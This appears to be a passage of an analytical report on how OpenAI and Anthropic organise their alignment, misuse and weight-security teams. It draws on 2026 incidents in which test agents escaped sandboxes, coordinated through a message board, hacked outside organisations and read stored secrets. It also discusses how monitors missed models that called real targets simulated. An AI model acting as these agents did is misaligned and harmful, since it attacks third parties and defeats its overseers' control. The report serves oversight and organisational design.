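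The same reply said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and intended to embed them in the company. Embedded assessors could see safety and security work side by side if their access covers both.

### Anthropic: separate areas under one policy

Anthropic's published goals for security, safeguards and alignment do not specify who reports to whom. In September 2026 the website The State of AI identified Evan Hubinger as the leader of alignment science. He had just written publicly that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

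Anthropic's main document spanning these areas is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company's precautions should keep up with its models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has chapters on the safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and provides for outside reviewers to examine risk reports. A risk report that covers both theft of the weights and misbehaviour by the model needs material from several teams, so writing one gives them a reason to share information. In its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July, Anthropic added that the voluntary frameworks it follows overlap considerably in their safety and security requirements.

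Holden Karnofsky, one of the people Anthropic hired to work on the policy, has close ties to its leaders. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he had joined as a "member of technical staff". He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president, and used to live with her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive. These ties could help him get them to listen when the policy is inconvenient. They could also make it awkward for colleagues to challenge him, or for him to challenge the Amodeis.

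The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from October 2026, reports that the committee had two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's name suggests that its remit could include alignment, misuse and theft of the weights. But its members are outside directors, so they learn about a dispute between the teams only if someone inside the company tells them.

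At Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The company intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the business. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board.

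### Anthropic's staff transfers of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would move more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects. Mathur reported the next day, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most of them came from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first long stage of training) and inference (running finished models). The new group included some of the company's senior technical leaders.

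The people reassigned in the November announcement came from the teams closest to the models, and they bring knowledge that their new projects need. Someone who has built reinforcement-learning tasks knows which ones are prone to reward hacking, and someone from inference knows the servers that hold the weights. Product engineers had made a similar move to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring.

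A transfer of 100 people would be substantial but not transformative. The Information, a technology news outlet, put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in an organisation chart last updated on 18 May 2026, so 100 people would be about 3 per cent, or less if the company has grown since. The seniority of those who move may matter more than their number, since a technical leader can bring authority as well as labour.

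Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says he would extend the delay if safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January. A few weeks earlier, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a safety team that stays the same size has roughly half as long to examine each advance.

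The delay connects safety and security more closely than the transfers do. Anthropic raised its safety and security standards for starting the next training run, so unfinished work on protecting the weights can delay training just as an alignment problem can. The teams therefore share a deadline and have a reason to tell each other about problems early. This arrangement would be a shared review if a named person also weighed both teams' findings and decided whether training may begin.

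According to Mathur, the security work included new, highly restricted computing clusters for training and running the most sensitive models, and Anthropic planned to move more of its research into similar ones. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For alignment, staff were improving training tasks and data. They were also checking whether each significant new algorithm would leave the model safe and possible to monitor before using it in training. The restricted clusters will probably affect alignment researchers too, because they will need access to the models inside.

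Anthropic also announced that it will experiment with a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody may use the model for research on making future models more capable. Staff working on security, alignment and safety can use it as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use, so they would have it for up to two weeks before other researchers can use it to build more capable models.

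*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation. According to Mathur, the legislation would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally. Such a law would oblige developers to combine findings from separate teams at a fixed point, however those teams are organised. Amodei also wants evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

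### How the two companies compare

OpenAI has merged safety with research, which differs from the merged team, the shared review and the interface role. Its safety and security functions remain separate, assuming Brockman still oversees security. The joint alert rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion calls on both functions to act in emergencies but leaves ordinary disagreements to the managers.

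Anthropic appears to have separate teams with some features of a shared review. Neither its November staff transfers nor its loan of product engineers in the spring amounts to a merger. Mathur reports which projects the transferred staff join but not who will manage them. If one leader ran both alignment and security projects and assigned the daily work in each, that would be a small merged team.

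Neither company's public description of its structure includes a role connecting safety and security. Korbak's work with METR came closest, but he linked OpenAI to an outside organisation and had no authority to settle matters between OpenAI's teams.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | With the other safety teams under Mia Glaese (July 2026) | Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (September 2026) |
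| Misuse | Saachi Jain is head of safety; leads for biological and cyber risks report to her (August 2026) | A safeguards organisation |
| Weight security | Security under Greg Brockman, according to press reports (March 2026) | A security team |
| Body whose name or remit spans the functions | Safety and Security Committee (October 2026) | Safety and risk committee of the board (October 2026) |
| Main change in 2026 | Safety merged with research | Staff moved from building models to safety and security work |
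| Arrangement | Separate safety and security, with a joint alert rule | Apparently separate teams, with joint standards before training |

The same comparison would work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. It requires identifying who runs alignment, misuse prevention and weight security at each company, and the lowest-level manager they all report to, directly or indirectly. Job titles are a poor guide because a "head of safety" may have no authority over weight security, and a "cybersecurity lead" may work on testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

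## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the gap between safety and security teams?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, but nobody stopped the tests. At Anthropic, nobody noticed the break-ins for months. Better links between safety and security teams might have helped OpenAI, but they would probably have made less difference at Anthropic, which was not watching most of these tests as they ran.

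### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to reach the internet from sandboxes meant to be closed. They were supposed to work alone, but they began using an internal server as a message board. By late June, agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, were using the board too. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on the same day in August.

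| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no action |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
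| 5 July | The server had failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board | Opened a security incident, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Security staff had closed the known flaw | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
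| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised them from its own investigation | Told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and blocked ExploitGym throughout the company |
| 21 July | | Announced OpenAI's involvement |

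The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. When OpenAI enquired on 17 July, it did not know that its own agents were the intruders.

OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the activity in late May. If it was an alignment or research team, its warning never reached the security staff who needed it, but if it was a team that maintains research computers, the warning may have been lost within the security and infrastructure side. OpenAI lists weak escalation, a failure to pass warnings to people with the authority to act on them, among the causes of the incident. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its post that they "should have".

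On 27 June, the responders advised continuing even though they knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The responders may have expected strange network traffic from a hacking test, as a security engineer naturally might after seeing that no outsider was involved. An alignment researcher might have worried more that agents in separate runs were passing each other messages. But this is guesswork, and the on-call staff may have included both kinds of specialist.

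The people leading the response to the server failure did not know about the message board that other responders had found eight days earlier. Monitoring tools had alerted incident responders both times, so the information may have been lost within the security function, between shifts. Joining safety and security would not prevent that unless the joint team also kept a record of past alerts and read it.

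The repair on 5 and 6 July is better evidence of a gap between the two functions. The security team treated the problem as an intrusion. It blocked the route to administrator control, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI describes no check of the models before the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. OpenAI had trained the model behind them while the old board existed, so repairing the server did not remove the behaviour.

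Alignment staff might have been able to warn the security team on 6 July, although some of the evidence would have been hard to find in time. OpenAI learned only from a later review of training records that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply during one training run. Other evidence was easier to get. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task were looking for help elsewhere. Whoever ran the test could have told the responders which tasks had never been solved.

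Outsiders have little to check this account against. When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident, it put its review under the Safety and Security Committee's oversight, and in late August it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents in training and testing. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research, covers the agents but does not establish who at OpenAI made which decisions.

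### OpenAI's new alert rules

OpenAI has since connected automated alerts to software that reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. A severe alert, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, pages staff at any hour and starts the 30-minute limit in the joint alert rule. If the notification and the response each took the full 30 minutes, a dangerous run could continue for an hour. Responders may stop it sooner, and OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

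On 27 June, responders confirmed that something odd was happening but let the test continue. Under the joint rule, a severe alert now leads to a pause unless somebody can show that it is false.

The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents took administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster and, from 14:43, read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. If OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, a pause 30 minutes after it would have come about two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

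The two rules name different people. Safety staff help decide what happens after a severe alert, but OpenAI lists only security and research personnel as recipients of the first notification. Its safety teams have been part of research since July, so "research" may include them. If it doesn't, a safety specialist might not hear about a worrying pattern until it has become an emergency.

OpenAI also plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who tells affected companies. The behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, which is roughly what the internal team saw in late May. OpenAI has also promised clarity about restarts, which matters because restarting the tests on 7 July gave the agents their second chance. It was still developing these rules when it described them in August.

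### Anthropic's security drive

In early April, months before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defences because its new Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, employees were using autonomous agents on a large scale, and new infrastructure was appearing quickly.

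The drive involved much of the company. Besides the 150 or so reassigned product engineers, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Staff retired old shared services, made internal services verify each other's identity, and made unexpected behaviour on the company's machines easier to detect. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

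Anthropic therefore had people from several functions working towards one security goal, but the company has admitted that they overlooked evaluations of its own models, especially those run by third parties. Staff monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It began the review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incident dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed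 the break-in.

The review had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR, and they revealed a fourth break-in, from January. This was the earliest known case. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months and was already about three months old when the security drive began. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using its own model to read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

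All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli security contractor. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither company knew. Anthropic calls this a misunderstanding with its partner. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He called the fix "very straightforward". OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular had overseen. This supports the conclusion in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the fault lay in the supply chain for evaluations.

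The gap was in what Anthropic's security drive covered, and nothing in its account suggests that one team held a warning that another needed. The measures Anthropic describes protected its own systems, and it says weaknesses in its internal security did not contribute to the break-ins. In these tests, outsiders needed protection from Anthropic's models, which were running on a contractor's machines. A test against fictional targets can look harmless, so a team worried about spies and stolen weights would understandably give it low priority. Staff who assess what models can do might have ranked it higher, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone asked them.

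### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were simulated, and Anthropic took this as a sign that they believed it. In September, after a longer study, it withdrew that judgement. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

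The change came from experiments on three of the four incidents. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package on a public site, became more willing to admit possible harm when the evidence of a real environment was clearer, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model, which Anthropic used only for research, had stopped its attack by itself, which the company cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. In most of the reruns, that model kept attacking.

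A separate test supports the later diagnosis. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. A misconfigured sandbox therefore can't explain what the model did.

Anthropic found the first three break-ins in about a day but needed more than a month to work out how much the models' own tendencies had contributed. By the end of August, it had resumed its cybersecurity tests while the alignment study was still under way. OpenAI had also restarted its tests before it understood its models' behaviour. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had first added several layers of protection, including a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Waiting for a full alignment diagnosis after every incident might stop a company from testing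 its models for weeks, so some restarts will have to rely on containment.

METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR has since published two other studies of Anthropic, but they are separate from that investigation and don't test Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's August risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. The second study, published in November, examined how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic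 using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that it is separate from the investigation.

### Would better monitoring have been enough?

Perhaps better monitoring would have been enough, without either company changing how its teams work together. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic also thinks checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have exposed its problem sooner. Its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably catch the behaviour from its incidents.

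This reading fits Anthropic fairly well. Nobody there had a warning to ignore, and a simple check of the sandbox would probably have prevented all four break-ins. Closer ties between Anthropic's alignment and security teams might have led somebody to ask about the contractor's sandboxes earlier, but there is no evidence that the lack of such ties caused the break-ins.

OpenAI's case is harder to explain this way. Before the agents reached Hugging Face, one team had seen the behaviour and monitoring tools had raised two alerts, but the response failed. Still, those alerts came from tools that watch networks and servers, which reveal little about what an agent is trying to do. If a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning had been in place, the responders on 27 June could have seen that the agents were looking for ways around their limits, and might have stopped the test. The estimate of more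 than a day also calls for some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitors with the incident in mind before testing them on the records.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that check transcripts after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor therefore classified the activity as causing no real harm. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use too long.

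OpenAI therefore had both problems. Its monitors did not cover the tests, and its staff did not combine what they already knew. If dangerous runs were stopped automatically, different teams would have less need to agree within the first half hour. They would still have to decide when to restart, which on 7 July required knowing both whether the server was secure and what the models had learned while it was insecure.

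## What is gained and lost when one team does both jobs?

A manager in charge of both security engineers and alignment researchers might have insisted on checking OpenAI's models as well as its server before the hacking tests restarted on 7 July 2026. But that manager could also have come from one profession and neglected the other's work, with nobody outside the team able to object. The debate over merging teams is largely about which outcome is more likely.

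### The case for one team

Separate teams keep separate lists of risks, so a problem that matters a little to both can go unfixed. Suppose an alignment team and a security team can each fix five problems this quarter, and a test cluster has an internet connection that nobody needs. The alignment team ranks it seventh because they don't expect the model to use it, and the security team ranks it seventh because few outsiders could find it, so neither team closes it. If one team kept a single list, somebody would probably notice that closing the connection removes two risks and rank it higher.

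Sharing can also save money. *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites* (Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2022), a study of plants that hold enough dangerous substances to fall under the European Union's Seveso III Directive on major accidents, gives the example of cameras used to detect both accidents and intruders. In *Integrating Process Safety and Process Security Risk Management*, a survey of 47 industry professionals, the reported advantages included better use of resources and less duplicated work, though these are opinions, not measured savings.

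A merged team can also analyse each system once for both accidents and attacks. Chemical engineers often use a hazard and operability study, in which a group goes through a plant's design and asks what could go wrong at each point. According to Ylönen and colleagues, these studies currently leave out deliberate causes and usually don't consider several failures happening at once, which an attacker could arrange. Security analysts often take the worst accident from the safety study and assume that an attacker would cause it, although an attack through the control system may have different consequences.

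Ylönen and colleagues developed a method called PHAROS to close this gap. Experts in the chemical process, the control system, accident prevention and security work together to trace how an attacker's change to a controller could close a valve or stop a pump, how that could raise the pressure, and whether a safeguard would act before the plant released anything dangerous. Nobody had tried the method in practice when Ylönen and colleagues published it.

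One team also needs only one on-call rota. If three alignment researchers and three security engineers run separate rotas, each person is on call every third week. On a joint rota, each is on call every sixth week, and anyone who notices something strange has one number to ring. But half the time, an alert will reach someone from the wrong profession, so everyone needs enough training to recognise when to wake a colleague.

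Given what happened at OpenAI, the strongest argument for merging is that it removes a hand-over between teams. To pass a warning to another team, somebody has to realise that it concerns that team, find the right person and explain it in words that person understands. If each step worked nine times in ten, only about 73 per cent of warnings would get through. A merger makes the first two steps easier. It helps less with the third, because specialists who share an office can still use the same word for different things. It also does not remove the hand-over between shifts, where OpenAI may have lost track of the message board.

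Paul Schulman, a political scientist, studies organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres. These organisations encourage staff to look for weak signals of trouble, and often let them stop work. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), Schulman argues that these habits would also help against attackers, and would help staff notice when a security measure undermines safety or the reverse. He concedes that the research doesn't make clear whether such organisations already pursue safety and security together.

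### The case against

One profession may crowd out the other. Schulman recalls the chief executive of a large utility telling a conference that good safety management "should take care of security too", a claim Schulman considered a convenient untruth. Todd La Porte, another contributor to the book, expects that whichever function an organisation set up first will shape how it treats the newer one. The pattern extends to research. The literature review *Bringing symmetry between and within safety and security cultures in high-risk organizations* concludes that scholars tend to analyse security culture with concepts borrowed from safety culture.

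When a team takes on a second function, the new one isn't always neglected. European aviation researchers turned a safety working group into a safety and security group, and their 2017 research agenda had a large security section. At an AI developer, the urgency of each function's work may matter more than which function is older or larger. Security alerts must be answered the same night, so a manager responsible for both functions could keep postponing a study of why a model deceives its testers without ever deciding to drop it.

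Specialists may also lose depth. David Brooks and Michael Coole, in the same book, compared what professional bodies expect corporate security and workplace safety staff to know. Both groups need to manage risks and projects, but they rely on different theories and technologies. Brooks and Coole conclude that merging the professions "only dilutes their understanding and boundaries". They based this on lists of expected knowledge, mostly from Australia, and didn't observe merged teams at work. Still, an alignment researcher who manages a security engineer can't easily judge the engineer's best work, and the engineer may leave if the top job usually goes to a researcher.

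Merging also makes trade-offs less visible to senior managers. Suppose a security engineer wants two more weeks to check a sandbox, and an alignment researcher wants the test results now. If they work in separate teams and neither gives way, the dispute goes to a more senior manager, who learns that the test carries a risk. In a merged team, their manager can allow one week and move on. The decision is faster and may well be right, but nobody above the team knows about it. A merged team can reduce this problem with little effort by recording such decisions and sending the record to someone outside the team.

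Finally, one weak leader can weaken both functions. Suppose that one manager in ten is bad at the job, and that a bad manager weakens every function he or she runs. If the quality of one manager tells you nothing about the other, the chances are:

| | Two separate managers | One manager for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither function is weak | 81% | 90% |
| Exactly one function is weak | 18% | 0% |
| Both functions are weak | 1% | 10% |

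The better choice depends on whether a disaster requires both functions to fail or only one. A sound sandbox can hold a model that tries to escape, and a well-behaved model won't exploit a poor sandbox, so an escape requires both to fail. In that case separate managers are safer, with a 1 per cent risk against 10 per cent for a merged team. If weakness in either function were enough for a disaster, the merged team would be safer, with a 10 per cent risk against 19 per cent for separate managers. In practice, the same chief executive often appoints both managers and may make the same mistake twice, which narrows the gap in both cases.

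Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommend "defence in depth", or using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still work. If one manager is responsible for two layers, both can have the same weakness.

### Open reporting and secrecy

Safety work depends on people reporting errors, including their own, because engineers can't learn from a near miss that nobody mentions. *Security risk management in Norwegian aviation meets nordic traditions of risk management* describes a related idea behind Nordic safety regulation, that people trust rules more if they have helped make them.

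Security work restricts who may see sensitive information. Schulman points out that even a ranking of likely targets can help attackers, who may choose a low-ranked one that nobody has defended.

In the literature on nuclear power, Ylönen and colleagues found an example of safety and security conflicting. When a plant shuts down for maintenance, safety staff want clear markings on critical components so that nobody touches them by mistake. Security staff would rather leave them unmarked, because the markings would show a saboteur what to damage.

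Safety staff rely on colleagues' honesty, while security staff have to consider that a colleague may be the attacker. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep out terrorists among the passengers. In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 used such a door to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountainside.

Merging the teams moves this conflict inside one team without resolving it. If 40 alignment researchers join 20 security engineers and everyone can read all working documents, three times as many people can learn about weaknesses that only the engineers knew before. The manager can restrict some files to the engineers, but this restores part of the old separation between the two groups.

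A merger could also discourage people from admitting mistakes. A researcher might copy test transcripts to an unapproved computer and then realise that they contain passwords. The security staff need to know at once so they can change the passwords. But if the researcher's own manager also investigates leaks by employees, the researcher may keep quiet. A merged team therefore needs either someone else to receive reports of honest mistakes or a clear promise about how it will treat people who come forward.

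Much of the conflict disappears if staff share the general pattern of an incident widely and restrict the sensitive details. OpenAI could have told every alignment researcher that agents in separate runs were using a server to pass messages. The flaw that gave the agents control of the server was more sensitive, and only the people repairing it needed the details until the software's maker had a fix. Separate teams can follow this rule as easily as a merged one.

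### Chemical plants and airports

Chemical companies have partly merged their safety and security functions. Ylönen and colleagues interviewed 23 people in Finland, Italy and the Netherlands, 11 of them from the chemical industry and the rest from regulators, industry confederations and a security company. Some plants have a single unit for environment, health, safety and security. Companies also record safety and security incidents in one system and hold emergency exercises that cover both.

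However, cybersecurity usually stays outside these arrangements, in an IT department that may be in another country. Plants also often analyse security threats and process accidents separately. IT specialists join some discussions of process safety, but Ylönen and colleagues doubt that these are long or frequent enough. They recommend permanent forums where specialists can learn each other's terms, and new jobs that require more than one kind of expertise. They also want to keep some separate methods and audits so that neither profession loses its special knowledge.

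AI developers could easily end up with a similar gap if they merged alignment with misuse prevention and left weight protection in the IT department. Calling the result "safety and security" could make the gap harder to notice. The interviews can't show whether the plants that joined more of their work had fewer accidents. All but one of the companies were multinationals, so the findings may not apply to small plants.

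*Organizational contradictions between safety and security*, by Pettersen and Bjørnskau, examines conflicts between safety and security work in civil aviation and ways of integrating the two. Schulman cites it to show that security measures can obstruct the easy access people need to work together. Bieder and Pettersen Gould count it among the few field studies that confirm such tension in daily work, though Pettersen Gould co-wrote it.

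Airport passenger screeners and safety staff have different training and equipment. Bieder and Pettersen Gould add that separate regulations and some of the airports' contracts reinforce the divide. An airport that put both groups under one manager would still have to satisfy both sets of rules. They also note that there is little research on managing safety and security together in practice, so a company that merges its teams to prevent accidents is relying mostly on argument rather than evidence.

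### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, attacks the company's own AI systems to find both security and safety problems. It started with security flaws and later added other harms, such as dangerous or offensive answers. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes its work. In one case, a video-processing AI application contained an outdated component that an attacker could exploit to reach internal systems. In another, the team examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress.

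"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" concludes that automated tools help testers cover more ground but can't replace human judgement. A language model can tell whether an answer contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on specialised subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity and biological weapons, which need experts. Testing also requires people who know other languages and cultures, and people with the emotional intelligence to judge a conversation with someone in distress. A joint team therefore gets its range of expertise by bringing different specialists together, which is easier than training everyone to do everything.

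Later in 2025, the team published a taxonomy of how AI agents fail, which still listed safety and security failures separately. Microsoft's example supports merging teams for testing, where specialists attack the same product for a limited time and then report what they find. It is weaker evidence for merging the teams that guard model weights or answer alerts at night, because those teams have to defend systems continuously.

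### Merging methods without merging people

Several AI publications recommend treating safety and security together, but they mostly combine lists and procedures. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 more specific variants, along with 25 categories of harmful content. It covers safety and security together because attackers combine them, for example by using one malicious prompt to get past a content filter while stealing training data.

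The Cisco researchers rated only their own framework, among those they compared, as covering every area they considered important, which is unsurprising because they chose the areas. An agent that breaks out of a test without an attacker's involvement may also be hard to place in their framework, which is built around attackers' goals and harmful content.

Ee and colleagues propose a broader approach, in which a developer lists its essential safety and security functions. A function is a category of activity, such as governance or protection against insiders, and several departments may share one. They also propose two catalogues of attackers' methods: one of attacks on AI models, for weight-security staff, and one of attacks that use the models, for misuse staff. Neither catalogue covers accidents or misaligned models. Ee and colleagues advise the catalogues' owners to consider limiting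 public access, since attackers could use the catalogues too.

A developer can adopt any of these frameworks without changing who manages whom. Two separate teams can keep one list of risks, and specialists can work together on a PHAROS analysis without sharing a manager. This brings some of the benefits of a merger with fewer drawbacks. But a shared list doesn't settle who decides when the teams disagree about it, or who is on call at night.

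Sharing methods also has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Bieder and Pettersen Gould warn that a method moved from one field to the other carries its assumptions with it. Safety methods, for instance, tend to assume that everyone in the organisation shares information. A security team that adopts a safety team's open incident database has to set rules for who can read it before anyone records a weakness there.

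### When a merged team works best

Small teams have the most to gain from merging. With six specialists, a joint rota puts each person on call half as often, and the manager can know everyone's work. The specialists also lose less, because they would have had few colleagues in their own profession anyway. George Boustras, another contributor to Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, writes that offices and other low-risk firms increasingly try to combine the duties of safety and security officers, though he gives no figures. One person may also hold both posts in the car industry. The savings matter less where a mistake could kill many people.

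A merger is hard to sustain as the team grows. A manager can perhaps direct the daily work of ten people, so a team of 60 needs several leads under the manager. If one leads the alignment researchers and another the security engineers, the company has two teams again, under one boss. The team stays merged only if each lead has a mixed group. This works best when each group looks after a single product or system, such as the sandboxes for hacking tests, because its members then have the same deadlines and need to know many of the same secrets.

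Merging teams also works better when their work calls for similar tools and similar levels of secrecy. Alignment and misuse staff can often use the same classifiers and read the same transcripts. Few people should have access to model weights, so merging the staff who protect the weights with a large research group would require either wider access or new barriers inside the team.

A merged team needs safeguards against its weaknesses. Specialists should have a senior member of their own profession who judges their work and has a say in their promotions, even if that person doesn't assign their daily tasks. The company also needs reviewers from outside the team, as car makers do for their more dangerous components.

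The team should also agree in advance when one job takes priority over the other. La Porte suggests that people close to a hazard develop rules for switching between safety and security, though he presents this as a hypothesis to test. An AI developer might decide that when an agent starts using somebody else's password, staff will first assume that an outsider controls the agent. They would stop it, preserve the evidence and tell only the people who need to act. Once they had ruled out an intruder, they would share the transcript with every alignment researcher who might recognise the behaviour.

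## Can shared reviews join teams that stay separate?

An alignment lead and a security lead can keep their own staff and managers and still make some decisions together at a scheduled shared review. This suits planned decisions, such as whether to start a training run, but a developer also needs rules for what happens between reviews.

In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) at the software company Red Hat recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for AI safety and AI security within one function that manages all AI risk. They argue that the two fields need different skills, since security relies on subjects such as cryptography and network security, while safety problems can involve philosophy and cognitive science. Among outsiders, a security flaw mostly concerns specialists and the companies that use the software, whereas a safety hazard may concern the general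 public.

Their other main reason is timing. A security flaw exists from the day the code is written and needs urgent repair once found. A safety hazard can appear years later, as people's use of a model or expectations of it change. This contrast is weaker at a frontier developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had learned bad behaviors within weeks of training, and stopping them was as urgent as fixing any software flaw.

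Sidhpurwala and colleagues also warn that managing safety and security separately will leave some risks unidentified. Developers that keep the two teams separate therefore need a way to connect them, such as a shared review.

### How a shared review runs

A complete review has six steps:

1. An event on a written list triggers the review. The list might include the start of a large training run, a test without safeguards, the first use of a new model by employees, a change in who can reach the weights, and a restart after an incident. Without a list, the people who want to go ahead also decide whether anybody checks their plan.
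2. The team making the request describes its plan once, for everyone. The alignment, misuse and weight-security teams each write their findings before they read the others', so that the first opinion doesn't sway the rest.
3. A coordinator lists the conflicts, meaning every point where one team's demand gets in the way of another's work. The coordinator also lists what each team has assumed about the others, for example that the sandbox has no internet connection.
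4. A named person approves the plan, refuses it or attaches conditions, and writes down the reasons. This person should not run the team that made the request. A team that disagrees can put its dissent in writing for a more senior executive.
5. The same person records what could still go wrong, how likely it seems, and who has accepted the risk.
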